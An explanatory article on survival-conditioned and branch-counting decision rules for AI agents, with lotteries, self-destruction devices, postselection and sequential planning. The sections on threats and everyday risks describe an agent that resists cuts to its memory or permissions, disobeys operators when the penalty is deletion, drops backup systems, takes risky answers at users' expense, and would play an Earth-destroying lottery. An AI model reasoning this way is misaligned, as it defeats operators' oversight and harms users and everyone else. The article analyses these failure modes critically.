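# How AI agents would act if they ignored worlds where they are destroyed, or counted branches instead of weighting them

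## What does it mean to ignore worlds where one is destroyed, or to count branches?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software, should choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring. The standard answer is to maximize expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

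Two small changes to this recipe produce very different agents. An agent might ignore every outcome it does not survive. Or it might believe that its universe divides into branches and treat them all as equally important, even though physics gives them very unequal sizes. Both ideas and most of the vocabulary come from an argument about quantum mechanics.

### Branches and their weights

Before anyone measures a particle, quantum mechanics describes it as a superposition, a combination of several states, each with a number called its amplitude. A measurement shows a single result, but under the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, 2002, last revised June 2026). Everett called each separate course of events a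 "branch". An agent that makes the measurement has a successor in each branch, with the same memories up to that point.

The weight of a branch is the square of its amplitude's absolute value, and the weights of all the branches add up to 1. If a particle has amplitude 0.1 for "up" and about 0.995 for "down", the "up" branch has weight 0.01 and the "down" branch has weight 0.99. Under the Born rule, the ordinary probability rule of quantum mechanics, the probability of an outcome is the total weight of the branches in which it occurs.

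Everyone in this debate accepts that the Born rule gives the right numbers, but they disagree about why a weight should be treated as a probability when every outcome happens. The encyclopedia entry postulates that it should, and concludes that believers in many worlds will care about their successors' worlds in proportion to weight. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, tries to derive the same policy from axioms of rational choice. Believing in branches does not by itself make an agent act strangely because, as Wallace notes, an agent who follows this policy makes exactly the same bets as an agent in a single, chancy world.

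### The thought experiment behind the idea

The idea of ignoring worlds where one is destroyed comes from a thought experiment called quantum suicide. Turchin, in *Forever and Again*, reports that Everett was probably the first to suppose that a branching universe implies some form of immortality, though Everett never said so publicly. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, thinks the first mention in print may be in a 1986 book by the physicist Euan Squires. Turchin also credits the roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1988, and Bruno Marchal, who was writing on computation and the mind. Tegmark (1997) made the idea famous in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, which appeared in a journal in 1998.

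Tegmark imagined a device controlled by a quantum measurement with two outcomes of equal weight. Either an observer hears a click, or the device destroys her too fast for her to perceive anything. The measurement repeats ten times. If there is only one world, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of hearing ten clicks. If there are many, some branch is certain to contain an observer who has heard all ten, and Tegmark argued that she should expect each click with certainty, because probabilities have no meaning for an observer who no longer exists. He meant this as a test of physics, in which an observer who heard ten clicks would have ruled out single-world theories with about 99.9 percent confidence. She could convince nobody else, because in almost all of the branches her assistant has seen her die.

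Few people defend the argument as a guide to what people should do. The encyclopedia entry rejects it because the branches without the observer have far more weight than the branch with her in it, and Mallah wrote his paper to debunk what he regards as a dangerous fallacy. But an artificial agent could carry out the arithmetic in the argument whether or not anyone can justify it.

### Three rules for valuing an action

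Suppose that an action leads to a set of outcomes, and write wᵢ for the weight of outcome i and uᵢ for its utility. The measure-weighted agent ("measure" is another word for weight) computes

V = Σ wᵢuᵢ, over all outcomes.

This is expected utility with branch weights as probabilities. Destruction, the permanent end of the agent, is another outcome with its own utility. Shutdown, where the operators switch the agent off for good, is a special case of destruction.

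The survival-conditioned agent computes

V = (Σ wᵢuᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ), with both sums over the survived outcomes only.

The division rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. Mallah calls the result "effective probability" and defines it as the measure of observers who see an outcome divided by the total measure of observers. As long as nobody dies, the total stays constant and effective probability is proportional to weight, so it is easy to use the two interchangeably. When some branches lose their observer, the total shrinks and the effective probabilities of the remaining branches go up, although nothing in those branches has changed. If the agent survives in none of an action's outcomes, the formula divides by zero and the action's value is undefined.

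The branch-counting agent ignores the weights. With N branches it computes

V = (1/N) Σ uᵢ, over all N branches.

Wallace remarks that people have reinvented the branch-counting rule innumerable times, and traces it to Graham in 1973. The rule is appealing because each branch contains a successor of the agent, and no successor can detect the weight of its own branch, so the agent seems to have no reason to care about weight. But the rule conflicts with the Born rule, since it makes a branch of weight 0.01 matter as much as a branch of weight 0.99.

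A worse problem is that the rule needs a number of branches, N, and physics does not supply one. Branches separate through decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings stops them from interfering with each other, but decoherence does not determine how finely to divide them. In Wallace's example, a measurement has two outcomes, one of which brings a reward of utility r, so a branch counter values it at r/2. If the branch with the reward then contains a second two-way measurement that doesn't affect the reward, there are three branches, two of them with the reward, and the value rises to 2r/3.

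Branches can also be counted in more than one way. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) distinguishes a rule that makes all branches equal at any given time from a rule that makes them equal at each split. Suppose the world splits into A and B, and B then splits in two. Under the first rule, A's share starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3 when B splits. Because A's share depends on what happens in B, the paper denies that this is a coherent probability rule. Under the second rule, A keeps its 1/2 and the two parts of B get 1/4 each. This rule is coherent but contradicts the Born rule, and the paper adds that it would allow faster-than-light signals. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) defends a newer counting method, based on decoherence, whose ratios agree with the Born rule, so an agent that used it would make the same choices as the measure-weighted agent.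 "Branch-counting agent" therefore means an agent that counts in the older way, inside a model of the world that fixes the number of branches. A programmer could write such a model even if physics offers none.

A variant drops the 1/N and adds up the utilities of the branches, so V = Σ uᵢ. An agent using this rule considers it better in itself to have more branches with positive utility. Mallah points out that if each branch holds a full observer, measuring a spin would amount to cloning oneself. He intends this as a reason to reject branch counting.

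The rules also differ in what they assume about physics. An agent can follow the survival-conditioned rule even in a world with a single future. It takes the probabilities of, say, a die roll or a disk failure, drops the outcomes it does not survive, and rescales the rest, which amounts to computing expected utility conditional on survival. The quantum argument for the rule also has a classical version, because a large enough universe contains many planets with near-identical copies of the same observer. Mallah uses that case to argue that quantum mechanics does nothing to make the reasoning valid. Counting, however, requires the agent to believe that several branches, or several copies of itself, will all be real, because an ordinary coin toss has only one result and leaves only one successor to count.

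### The standard lottery

One example, which we will call the standard lottery, shows how the rules differ. An agent can decline and receive utility 10 for certain, or play, with a 1 percent chance of 100 and a 99 percent chance of 9. Under ordinary expected utility, playing is slightly worse than declining, because its expected utility is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91.

Suppose the agent can also play the lottery under an arrangement that automatically destroys it if it loses. A quantum measurement decides the lottery, with one branch for winning and one for losing, so that the branch-counting agent has branches to count. The measure-weighted agent and the branch-counting agent both value destruction at 0.

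| Option | Measure-weighted | Survival-conditioned | Branch-counting (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Play | 9.91 | 9.91 | 54.5 |
| Play, with destruction on losing | 1 | 100 | 50 |

The measure-weighted agent declines the destructive option because the option would replace a likely 9 with a likely 0. The agent values it at 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.

The survival-conditioned agent assigns declining and plain play the same values as the other agent does, and it would also decline if those were its only options. When destruction is impossible, the weights of the surviving outcomes sum to 1 and the two formulas give the same result, so only bets that risk destruction can distinguish the agents. In the destructive option, the agent survives only if it wins, so it values the option at (0.01 × 100) / 0.01 = 100. The chance of winning is still 1 percent, but the agent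 leaves the other 99 percent out of its average.

The branch-counting agent goes wrong, if it is wrong, somewhere else. It plays the plain lottery because the tiny winning branch makes up half of its average: (100 + 9) / 2 = 54.5. Destruction on losing lowers this to (100 + 0) / 2 = 50. So it gambles eagerly but has no wish to be destroyed, and it would give up as much as 4.5 units of utility to have the destructive arrangement removed. The agent that adds branches up also gambles, at 109 for plain play and 100 for the destructive version, against 10 for declining. (If the measurement takes place even when the agent declines, declining leaves two branches at 10 each and is worth 20.)

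### Zero utility, omission and belief in immortality

Discussions of these agents often fail to distinguish between giving destruction a utility of zero, leaving it out of the average, and believing that one cannot die.

Giving destruction a utility of zero is an ordinary valuation. The zero has no special meaning, because adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice. The agent's choices depend on how the utility of destruction compares with the utilities of the other outcomes. In the standard lottery, destruction is 10 below declining, and the measure-weighted agent avoids the destructive option. If we subtract 20 from every other utility and leave destruction at 0, the same agent prefers the destructive option, at 0.8, to declining, at −10. It still takes the worlds where it is destroyed into account, but declining is now worse than not existing.

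Omitting destruction from the calculation is different from assigning it a utility. Suppose that destruction is worth −1,000 instead of 0. The measure-weighted agent now values the destructive option at 1 − 990 = −989. The survival-conditioned agent still values it at 100, and would do so whatever utility its designers gave destruction, because its calculation leaves that utility out. This agent acts as if destruction were exactly as good as the average of the outcomes it survives. If destruction is given a utility of 100 in the destructive option, the ordinary weighted sum is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. No fixed utility for destruction could reproduce this behavior in general, because the value needed changes from option to option.

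Dividing by the weight of the surviving branches matters more here than leaving out the others. Mallah's formula for utility multiplies measure by quality of life and sums the results over branches and people. A person who is dead in a branch has no measure there, so omitting them from that part of the sum has the same effect as assigning them a utility of zero. The surviving branches gain weight only if the agent then divides by the total weight that remains. Mallah quotes two philosophers who disagree on this point. David Papineau held that an outcome without his future experiences is worth less to him than an outcome with them, which keeps the empty branch in the comparison. Paul Tappenden replied that when death is at stake, a person's expectations may differ from the weights of the branches.

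Belief in immortality is a view about what will happen, or about what the agent will experience. Turchin formally defines it as the claim that for every moment of an observer's experience, there is at least one later moment of the same observer's experience. He concedes that this definition tacitly assumes that the mere existence of such a later moment counts as survival. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls those who accept the conclusion immortalists, and describes them as assigning a subjective probability of 1 to their own survival. It calls their opponents mortalists, and includes Papineau and Wallace among them. Mortalists like these also believe in the branches, and they can accept that a later moment exists in some branch while still giving weight to the branches without one.

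An immortalist who puts a survival probability of 1 into the expected-utility formula gets 100 for the destructive option, just as the survival-conditioned agent does. But an agent can have either the belief or the rule without the other. An agent may be sure that some successor will always exist and still care about how much weight its successors have, in which case it declines. A survival-conditioned agent need not believe anything unusual. It can correctly predict that its operators have a 99 percent chance of finding it destroyed, then choose by a formula that leaves that figure out. Mallah reports that the advocates he argued with wanted what other people want and had confused measure with probability. Explaining the distinction might therefore be enough to change people's minds. But an artificial agent whose designers wrote the division into its objective could understand the distinction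 and still take the destructive option.

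## How would a survival-conditioned agent play a lottery?

A survival-conditioned agent can raise the value it assigns to a lottery, without improving any of the prizes, by arranging to be destroyed in the outcomes it doesn't want. It then averages only over the remaining outcomes, with their weights rescaled to sum to one.

A lottery pays 8 with 50 percent probability, 12 with 49 percent and 100 with 1 percent. Without destruction, the agent values it at 4 + 5.88 + 1 = 10.88. The 8 is below that average, so the agent arranges to be destroyed if it draws the 8, and the average over the remaining two outcomes is 6.88 / 0.5 = 13.76. The 12 is now below average, so the agent removes it too, leaving only the 100. An agent that can freely choose in which outcomes it is destroyed always ends up with only the best one, because removing any outcome below the average raises the average. This is true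 for any probability of the best outcome above zero.

### What destruction is worth to the agent

A plan is a complete arrangement, including the outcomes that trigger destruction. For any plan, let S be the total weight of the outcomes the agent survives, and let A be the sum of weight times utility over those outcomes. The agent wants the plan with the largest A/S. Let λ be that largest value, and assume for now that every plan leaves some chance of survival, so S is never zero.

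Since no plan has a ratio above λ, every plan satisfies A − λS ≤ 0, and only the best plans reach 0. An agent that maximizes A − λS therefore picks the same plans as an agent that maximizes A/S. Adding the constant λ changes no choice, and it turns the expression into

A + λ(1 − S).

The term 1 − S is the weight of the outcomes the agent does not survive, so the expression is ordinary expected utility over all outcomes, with destruction worth λ. The survival-conditioned agent chooses exactly as an ordinary agent would if it thought destruction was as good as the best survivor average it could achieve.

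λ, the value assigned to destruction, depends on the plans available. If the prize in the standard lottery rises from 100 to 1,000, λ rises to 1,000 too. Using λ gives the right choice of plan, but not always the right ranking of the plans the agent rejects.

The argument is standard in fractional programming, the part of optimization that deals with ratios. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, credit the general version to a 1967 paper by Dinkelbach and state it for minimizing a ratio, again requiring a positive denominator. Dinkelbach also gave a way to find λ, which the agent doesn't know at the start. The agent guesses a value for destruction, finds the best plan at that value, and uses that plan's actual ratio as its next guess.

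In the standard lottery, the agent can start by guessing that destruction is worth 10, the amount it gets by declining. Declining then gives 10, plain play gives 9.91, and playing with destruction on losing gives 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The destructive plan scores highest, and its survivor average is 100, so the next guess is 100. With that guess, the destructive plan gives 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and the other two still give 10 and 9.91. The best plan's survivor average now equals the guess, so the agent values destruction at 100.

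A more intuitive route to the same number appears in Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, who borrow a device that sends every failed run back to the start. An agent that could replay the lottery for free each time it lost would value it at x = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99x, which gives x = 100. The survival-conditioned agent treats destruction as a free replay. (With rewards along the way, the trick gives only an upper bound, because a restarted run can keep what it earned in failed attempts.)

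If the agent could get 100, it would rather be destroyed than survive with 99, so the outcomes it removes need not be bad in the ordinary sense. It also doesn't care how likely it is to survive. Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, point out that such a policy may have only a very small probability of reaching its goal. If failure counted as zero instead of being ignored, the agent would have a reason to make success likely.

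### Several choices in a row

Most agents make many choices, and each one affects what they can do next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a reward for each action. Baier and colleagues study how to maximize the average total reward on the way to a goal state, counting only the runs that reach it. They had programs and machines in mind, and ask, for example, how much energy a system might use if it finishes all its jobs within an hour. The same mathematics fits the survival-conditioned agent if reaching the goal means surviving and missing it means destruction.

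Their main example begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent collects a fixed reward r and finishes safely. On tails, it can gamble repeatedly or leave safely at any point with what it has gained so far. Each gamble adds 1 to its gains and then has a 50 percent chance of destroying the agent.

Suppose r is 10. If the agent always leaves at once on tails, its average is 5. If it gambles forever, it never survives tails, so only heads counts and the average is 10. The best policy is to gamble until it has gained r + 2 = 12 and then leave, which gives about 10.0005. The agent then survives only one in 4,096 tails runs. Almost all the improvement over 5 comes from removing the other tails runs from the average, and the last 0.0005 comes from the rare runs that reach 12.

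A survival-conditioned agent has to consider what it has already earned, because destruction removes the whole run from the average, including those earnings. An agent that adds up rewards can ignore past reward, which adds the same amount to every option it has left. In this lottery, destruction is worth about 10 to the survival-conditioned agent. It gambles if it would leave with a gain of 3, which is about 7 worse than destruction, and stops if it would leave with 12, which is about 2 better. Baier and colleagues prove that, whenever the best average is finite, there is a level of accumulated reward above which the best policy is always to maximize the chance of reaching the goal. Below that level, the agent may be reckless with its survival.

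The right number of gambles also depends on r, the reward for heads, even though an agent already in the tails state can never receive it. An ordinary agent in that state would ignore r, but the survival-conditioned agent needs it because the heads reward helps set the average that a tails outcome has to exceed.

Planning for this objective is hard. Baier and colleagues show that deciding whether the best average exceeds a given number is PSPACE-complete, even when no state can recur. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though doing so may take an enormous amount of time. Piribauer and Baier show that the problem is also PSPACE-hard for an agent that counts failed runs as zero, so the division by S isn't the only source of the difficulty.

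Sometimes there is no best plan. In an example from Piribauer and Baier, an agent's score goes up by 1 or down by 2 with equal probability at each step, and the agent may stop at any time and keep its score. The chance of ever reaching a score of k is 1/φᵏ, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. If the agent stops only at k and counts only the runs in which it stops, its average score is k, so a higher target is always better. An agent that counted the runs in which it never stops as zero would stop at 2.

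Mathematicians also study this objective in continuous time, as the "conditional control" problem that Pierre-Louis Lions introduced in lectures at the Collège de France in 2016. In *Optimal control of conditioned processes with feedback controls*, Achdou, Laurière and Lions (2019) average the cost only over paths that have stayed inside a given region, and note that the probability of still being inside shrinks over time. In *Non-standard Stochastic Control with Nonlinear Feynman-Kac Costs*, Carmona, Laurière and Lions (2023) justify the formulation with a model from evolutionary biology. In *Particle Approximation for Conditional Control with Soft Killing*, Carmona and Daudin (2025) approximate a relaxed version of the problem with many interacting particles.

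### Why the agent needs precommitment

Suppose the agent has no automatic device and merely intends to destroy itself if it loses the standard lottery. Once it has lost, it can either continue with utility 9 or destroy itself. Destroying itself leaves no surviving outcomes to average over, so the formula gives 0/0. The agent has no reason to prefer that to 9.

An agent that can foresee this won't play. If it knows it would keep the 9, its choice is between plain play, worth 9.91, and declining, worth 10. To get its 100, it needs a precommitment, an arrangement made in advance that fixes what happens later regardless of what the agent prefers by then. A mechanism that acts on the result without consulting the agent would be enough.

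The same conflict can arise when destruction isn't certain. *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (Nutz and Zhang, 2019) studies when an agent should stop a process and take a payoff if it cares only about the cases where it still exists when it stops. The agents can't condition on an event of probability zero, so they never average over an empty set of cases. In the paper's example, a process moves up or down twice, with equal probability each time. After a first move up, the agent can stop and take 10. After a first move down, it can stop and take 3, or wait. If it waits, a move up pays 2 and a second move down destroys the agent.

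At the start, the agent's best plan is to stop at 10 if the first move is up and wait if it is down. This plan averages (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 2) / 0.75 = 22/3, or about 7.33, while stopping in both cases averages 6.5. But once the first move has gone down, the agent compares 3 now with an average of 2 if it waits, so it abandons the plan and takes the 3.

The agent reverses its plan because λ, the value it assigns to destruction, falls, even though its utilities for the payoffs stay the same. At the start, destruction is worth 7.33, so waiting after a move down is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7.33, or about 4.67, which is more than 3. After the move down, the 10 is out of reach and the best average the agent can still arrange is 3. Destruction is then also worth 3, so waiting is worth only 2.5. Following the economist R. H. Strotz, Nutz and Zhang call an agent "sophisticated" if it foresees such reversals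 and chooses only plans that it will later carry out. Here, a sophisticated agent settles for 6.5.

Reconsidering doesn't always make the agent safer. In the coin-toss example with r = 10, the agent plans to gamble on tails until it has gained 12. If it recalculates in the tails state with a gain of k, leaving is worth k, while gambling once more and then leaving is worth k + 1, because the agent ignores the outcome in which the gamble destroys it. Gambling again therefore looks better whatever k is, so the agent continues past 12 until a gamble destroys it, which happens with probability 1. A precommitment to stop at 12 would give it a chance of surviving.

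An agent also needs less commitment if new lotteries keep turning up. After losing the first lottery and ending up at 9, it would enter a second one that automatically destroys it if it loses, because that is worth 100 to it. It only needs a commitment mechanism that works within each lottery.

### When the device fails

So far the device has always worked. Suppose that it sometimes fails, and that a loser who survives the failure is damaged, with a utility of −50. If the failure rate is f, the survivor average for the standard lottery is

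(0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × f × (−50)) / (0.01 + 0.99f).

| Failure rate | Survivor average | Share of survivors who are damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 86.5 | 9% |
| 1% | 25.4 | 50% |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 60% |
| 2% | 0.3 | 66% |
| 5% | −24.8 | 83% |

A device that works 99 times out of 100 sounds reliable, yet about half of the survivors come out damaged, because losers are 99 times as common as winners. The plan stops paying when its average falls below the 10 that the agent gets by declining, at a failure rate of about 1.5 percent. In general, if p is the chance of winning, G the prize, d the value of declining and D the utility of a damaged survivor, the agent plays only if

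f < [p / (1 − p)] × [(G − d) / (d − D)].

When a prize is unlikely, the device failure rate the agent can tolerate is roughly proportional to the chance of winning. If the chance of winning is ten times smaller, the device must fail about a tenth as often, unless the prize grows to compensate.

The damage from a failed device deters the agent more than the failure itself. If a failed device left losers with their original 9, the plan would beat declining at any failure rate below about 91 percent. The agent also cares very little about the opposite error, destroying winners. Suppose a new device destroys half of the winners by mistake but lets through only 0.1 percent of the losers instead of 1 percent. The survivor average rises from about 25 to about 75, so the agent prefers the new device even though it halves the chance of winning.

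When the odds of winning are long, even a very reliable device may not be reliable enough. One example from online discussion has a lottery with a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of winning and a device that fails once in a million. Among 2,000,000 branches of equal weight, one contains a winner, about two contain damaged losers, and the agent does not survive in the rest. The original post gives survivors a one-in-three chance of damage, but its figures imply two in three. With a prize of 100 and damage at −50, the average is (100 − 50 − 50) / 3 = 0, so the agent declines. It would play for any prize above 130.

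### Guessing a key, and computing with postselection

Guessing a secret is the most extreme lottery of this kind. A 128-bit encryption key is one of 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible strings of binary digits. A survival-conditioned agent could guess once at random, use a perfect device to destroy itself if the guess is wrong, and value this plan as if it already had the key.

A single guess is right with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹. Unless the device fails less often than that, most survivors will have a wrong key. At one failure in a million, survivors with a wrong key outnumber those with the right one by about 3 × 10³² to 1. Twenty independent devices that each fail 1 percent of the time would, in theory, all fail together rarely enough. But a power cut or a bug that affected all twenty would also have to be rarer than 3 in 10³⁹, and nobody could show that for a real machine. So an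 agent with a realistic estimate of its hardware's failure rate would not guess, though one that assumed the rate was zero would.

Computer scientists have worked out what the trick could achieve if nothing ever failed. They call it postselection, which means discarding every run of a computation in which some chosen event does not occur. Scott Aaronson calls it "anthropic computing" when the user's own existence depends on the output. The simplest use is solving problems in the class NP, such as finding values for the variables that make a long logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are easy to check but may be hard to find. The computer guesses at random and keeps only the runs in which the guess works.

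If no solution exists, no run remains, and the average is again taken over nothing. Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* gives a fix. With n variables, the computer does nothing with probability 2⁻²ⁿ and guesses otherwise. If a solution exists, a random guess finds it with probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so successful runs are about 2ⁿ times as likely as idle ones. A user who finds that the computer did nothing can therefore be almost certain that no solution exists.

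In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2004), Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in the class PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether at least half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true, which seems harder than finding one setting that does. Let s be the number of settings that work, out of 2ⁿ. By postselecting twice, the computer prepares a single quantum bit whose two amplitudes are proportional to s and 2ⁿ − 2s, with an adjustable factor that scales one relative to the other. The second amplitude is positive only if fewer than half of the settings work. The computer tries factors from 2⁻ⁿ to 2ⁿ, and repeated measurements show whether the second amplitude is positive.

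Postselection has limits even in theory. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* says the postselected classes are larger than NP but believed to be strictly smaller than PSPACE. If so, a computer with perfect postselection still couldn't solve every planning problem that a survival-conditioned agent might face in a Markov decision process. Reliability is also a problem here, since Aaronson warns that when one computation depends on the output of another and then postselects, "any nonzero error probability could be magnified arbitrarily". The failing device has the same problem, because keeping only the rare runs that succeed also keeps the rare runs that went wrong.

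A real agent that tried any of this would gain no computing power. Its chance of guessing the key would still be 3 in 10³⁹, and its operators would almost certainly find it destroyed and the key still secret. Aaronson considers adopting a principle of physics that nothing can solve the hardest NP problems efficiently, and concludes that anyone who accepts it should also reject anthropic reasoning that lets observers condition on their own existence however they like. That principle would constrain an observer's beliefs, but it would not change a survival-conditioned agent's objective.

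## Which everyday risks would it take, and which would it avoid?

Most dangers don't involve a self-destruction device. For example, an agent might have to send its only hardware into a burning building or run untested code on itself. A survival-conditioned agent values such an option by its average utility over the outcomes in which the agent survives, so a danger affects its choice only if it changes that average.

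Many of its decisions would match an ordinary agent's. If every option leaves the agent with the same chance of survival, dividing by that chance scales all the values equally and changes no choice. *Quantum immortality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for choosing long-term investments by how they would do in the worlds where humanity survives, since the investor benefits only there. An ordinary agent could agree for the same reason.

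The two agents can disagree about whether to invest. Suppose an agent has an even chance of being destroyed before an investment matures, and must choose between 10 now and 15 later. If destruction counts as 0, the measure-weighted agent values investing at 7.5 and takes the 10. The survival-conditioned agent ignores the chance of destruction, so it values investing at 15 and invests.

### Fatal and survivable failures

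A project has a 95 percent chance of destroying the agent and a 5 percent chance of yielding utility 12, and the alternative is a guaranteed utility of 10. The measure-weighted agent values the project at 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and declines. The survival-conditioned agent values it at (0.05 × 12) / 0.05 = 12 and accepts. It would accept the same payoff at any chance of survival above zero.

A second project looks much safer. It has a 99 percent chance of utility 12 and a 1 percent chance of permanent damage that the agent survives, with a utility of −300. Its value is 0.99 × 12 − 0.01 × 300 = 8.88, so the agent refuses it. If the accident destroyed the agent instead of damaging it, the value would rise to 12 and the agent would accept.

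The measure-weighted agent would make the same two choices about the second project, because it also ranks −300 below destruction. *Quantum suicide*, a short online essay, compares two lotteries that differ only in whether the loser survives, and argues that the choice between them should depend almost entirely on whether a loser would rather not exist. The survival-conditioned agent prefers the fatal version far more often. Suppose the damage is slight and leaves the agent at 11. The measure-weighted agent prefers the version it survives, which it values at 11.99, to the fatal version, which it values at 11.88. The survival-conditioned agent prefers the fatal version, which it values at 12, because it treats destruction as just as good as the best average it can get.

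Suppose a shield cuts the first project's risk of destruction from 95 percent to 5 percent but uses up 0.1 units of utility. The measure-weighted agent would accept the shield, because the project would then be worth 0.95 × 11.9, or about 11.3. For the survival-conditioned agent, the shield only lowers the project's value from 12 to 11.9, so it would reject it. But it would give up as much as 2 units to prevent the 1 percent injury in the second project, since that would still leave the project worth as much as the safe option's 10. It would give up just as much for a modification that made the injury fatal, so it would choose whichever change used up less utility. In a real machine, that might mean leaving out the backup system that turns a total failure into a partial one.

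Real accidents are seldom certain to destroy the agent, and a few damaged survivors can greatly lower the average, as they do when a self-destruction device fails. The agent would accept the first project only if fewer than about one accident in 2,900 left a survivor at −300. It would therefore avoid many ordinary hazards, such as fires, falls and power surges, which often damage a machine without destroying it.

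An agent can also take odd risks without ignoring its own destruction. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards add to or reduce a budget. When the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and earns nothing more. It still counts the runs that end this way, but it can never lose more than it has left.

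Their example is an AI assistant whose user ends the conversation once the user's accumulated satisfaction runs out. The assistant has three options:

- Asking for more detail gains 1 for certain.
- A moderate answer gains 10 with 90 percent probability and otherwise loses 20.
- An extremely detailed answer gains 10 with 95 percent probability and otherwise loses 100.

With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10. The options are then worth 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the extreme answer. When many rounds remain and the budget is low, it avoids risk so that it can stay in the conversation and earn more later.

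A survival-conditioned assistant that treated the end of the conversation as destruction would have no such reason for caution. Suppose the budget is 60 in the last round, so that the assistant would survive a loss of 20 but not 100. The assistant in the paper would value the moderate answer at 7 and the extreme one at 6.5, so it would choose the moderate one. The survival-conditioned assistant would also value the moderate answer at 7, but it would value the extreme one at 10 and choose it, because it would ignore the cases where that answer fails and the conversation ends.

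A larger penalty for the worst outcome would not help with either assistant. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that their agent ignores any loss beyond its budget, and the survival-conditioned agent ignores that outcome entirely. Rewarding a safer option can work, since both agents count that reward. In either case, the user is still there after the conversation ends and bears the loss.

### What it does about threats to itself

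The agent would not resist deletion to preserve itself, although it might still bet on when its operators press the shutdown button. But it would try to stop them from reducing its memory, withdrawing its permissions or slowing it down, because it would survive those changes and have lower utility afterwards.

Because the agent ignores worlds where it is destroyed, losing resources can deter it more than the threat of deletion. Suppose it gets 10 by obeying an instruction and 12 by disobeying without being caught, and the operators catch 90 percent of disobedience. If they delete the agent when they catch it, it values disobeying at 12 and disobeys. If they instead cut its resources, leaving it with 5, it values disobeying at 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.7 and obeys.

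The agent does value survival in outcomes that are better than average. Suppose it has an equal chance of ending up in a good situation worth 12 or a poor one worth 8, and then faces a 50 percent risk of destruction in either. Its average across the cases where it survives is 10. A shield that worked only in the good situation would raise that average to 10.67, because the good situation would make up a larger share of those cases. A shield that worked only in the poor situation would lower the average to 9.33, so the agent would pay to have it removed. A shield that worked in both would change nothing. The agent will therefore pay for protection only if it raises the good situation's share of the cases where it survives.

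### Its own fate or whole worlds

Ignoring one's own destruction could mean either of two things, and a doomsday version of the lottery from online discussion distinguishes them. A machine enters a quantum lottery and destroys the Earth if it loses. In every branch where the Earth survives, the player has won. Nobody is left in the other branches to suffer from the player's absence, which removes a common objection to playing.

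Suppose an agent's utility has two parts. Its own share is 10 if it declines to gamble and 100 if it wins. The rest of the world is worth 1,000 if intact and 0 if destroyed, and destroying only the agent lowers that value by 50. An agent that ignores only its own fate averages its own share over the outcomes it survives, but averages the value of the rest of the world over all outcomes. An agent that ignores whole worlds where it is destroyed averages both parts over the outcomes it survives. If the chance of winning is 1 percent, these agents value the options as follows.

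| Option | Ignores only its own fate | Ignores whole worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Play, agent destroyed on losing | 1,050.5 | 1,100 |
| Play, Earth destroyed on losing | 110 | 1,100 |

Both agents play the version that destroys only the agent. The agent that ignores only its own fate would decline this version if the loss to other people from its absence exceeded about 91, and it never plays the doomsday version. The agent that ignores whole worlds treats the two versions the same, so it plays both.

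The survival-conditioned formula gives each outcome a single utility and drops any outcome the agent does not survive, so the agent ignores everything that happens in those worlds. Unselfish goals would not make this agent safe. If its utility measured only the welfare of people on Earth, it would still play the doomsday lottery for any prize that benefited them, because it would leave out every world in which they had died with it.

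The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Nutz and Zhang give the example of a company that ignores the states in which it is bankrupt, because it no longer exists in them, even though its creditors do.

### How long it has to survive

To apply the formula, a designer must also decide how long the agent has to last for an outcome to count as survived. Suppose the agent can choose between three plans:

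- The safe plan gives utility 10, and the agent lasts for ever.
- The project has a 50 percent chance of giving 12 with no lasting harm. Otherwise it causes slow damage, with a total utility of −20, which destroys the agent after ten years.
- The long shot has a 1 percent chance of permanent protection and a utility of 15. Otherwise it gives 5, and the agent lasts a century.

| Plan | Must survive one year | Must survive 20 years | Must survive for ever |
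|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Project | −4 | 12 | 12 |
| Long shot | 5.1 | 5.1 | 15 |

If the agent counts only outcomes in which it survives at least one year, it still counts the project's damaged outcomes and chooses the safe plan. If it must survive 20 years, it ignores those outcomes and chooses the project. If it must survive forever, it ignores the 99 percent of outcomes in which the long shot fails, and chooses the long shot.

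Real hardware is certain to fail eventually, so the last requirement leaves no outcomes to average. Nutz and Zhang describe a related problem for an agent that can stop and collect a reward at any time. If the reward always grows and destruction is certain in the end, the agent always prefers to wait. But an agent that waits forever never collects, so there is no plan that it would both choose and carry out.

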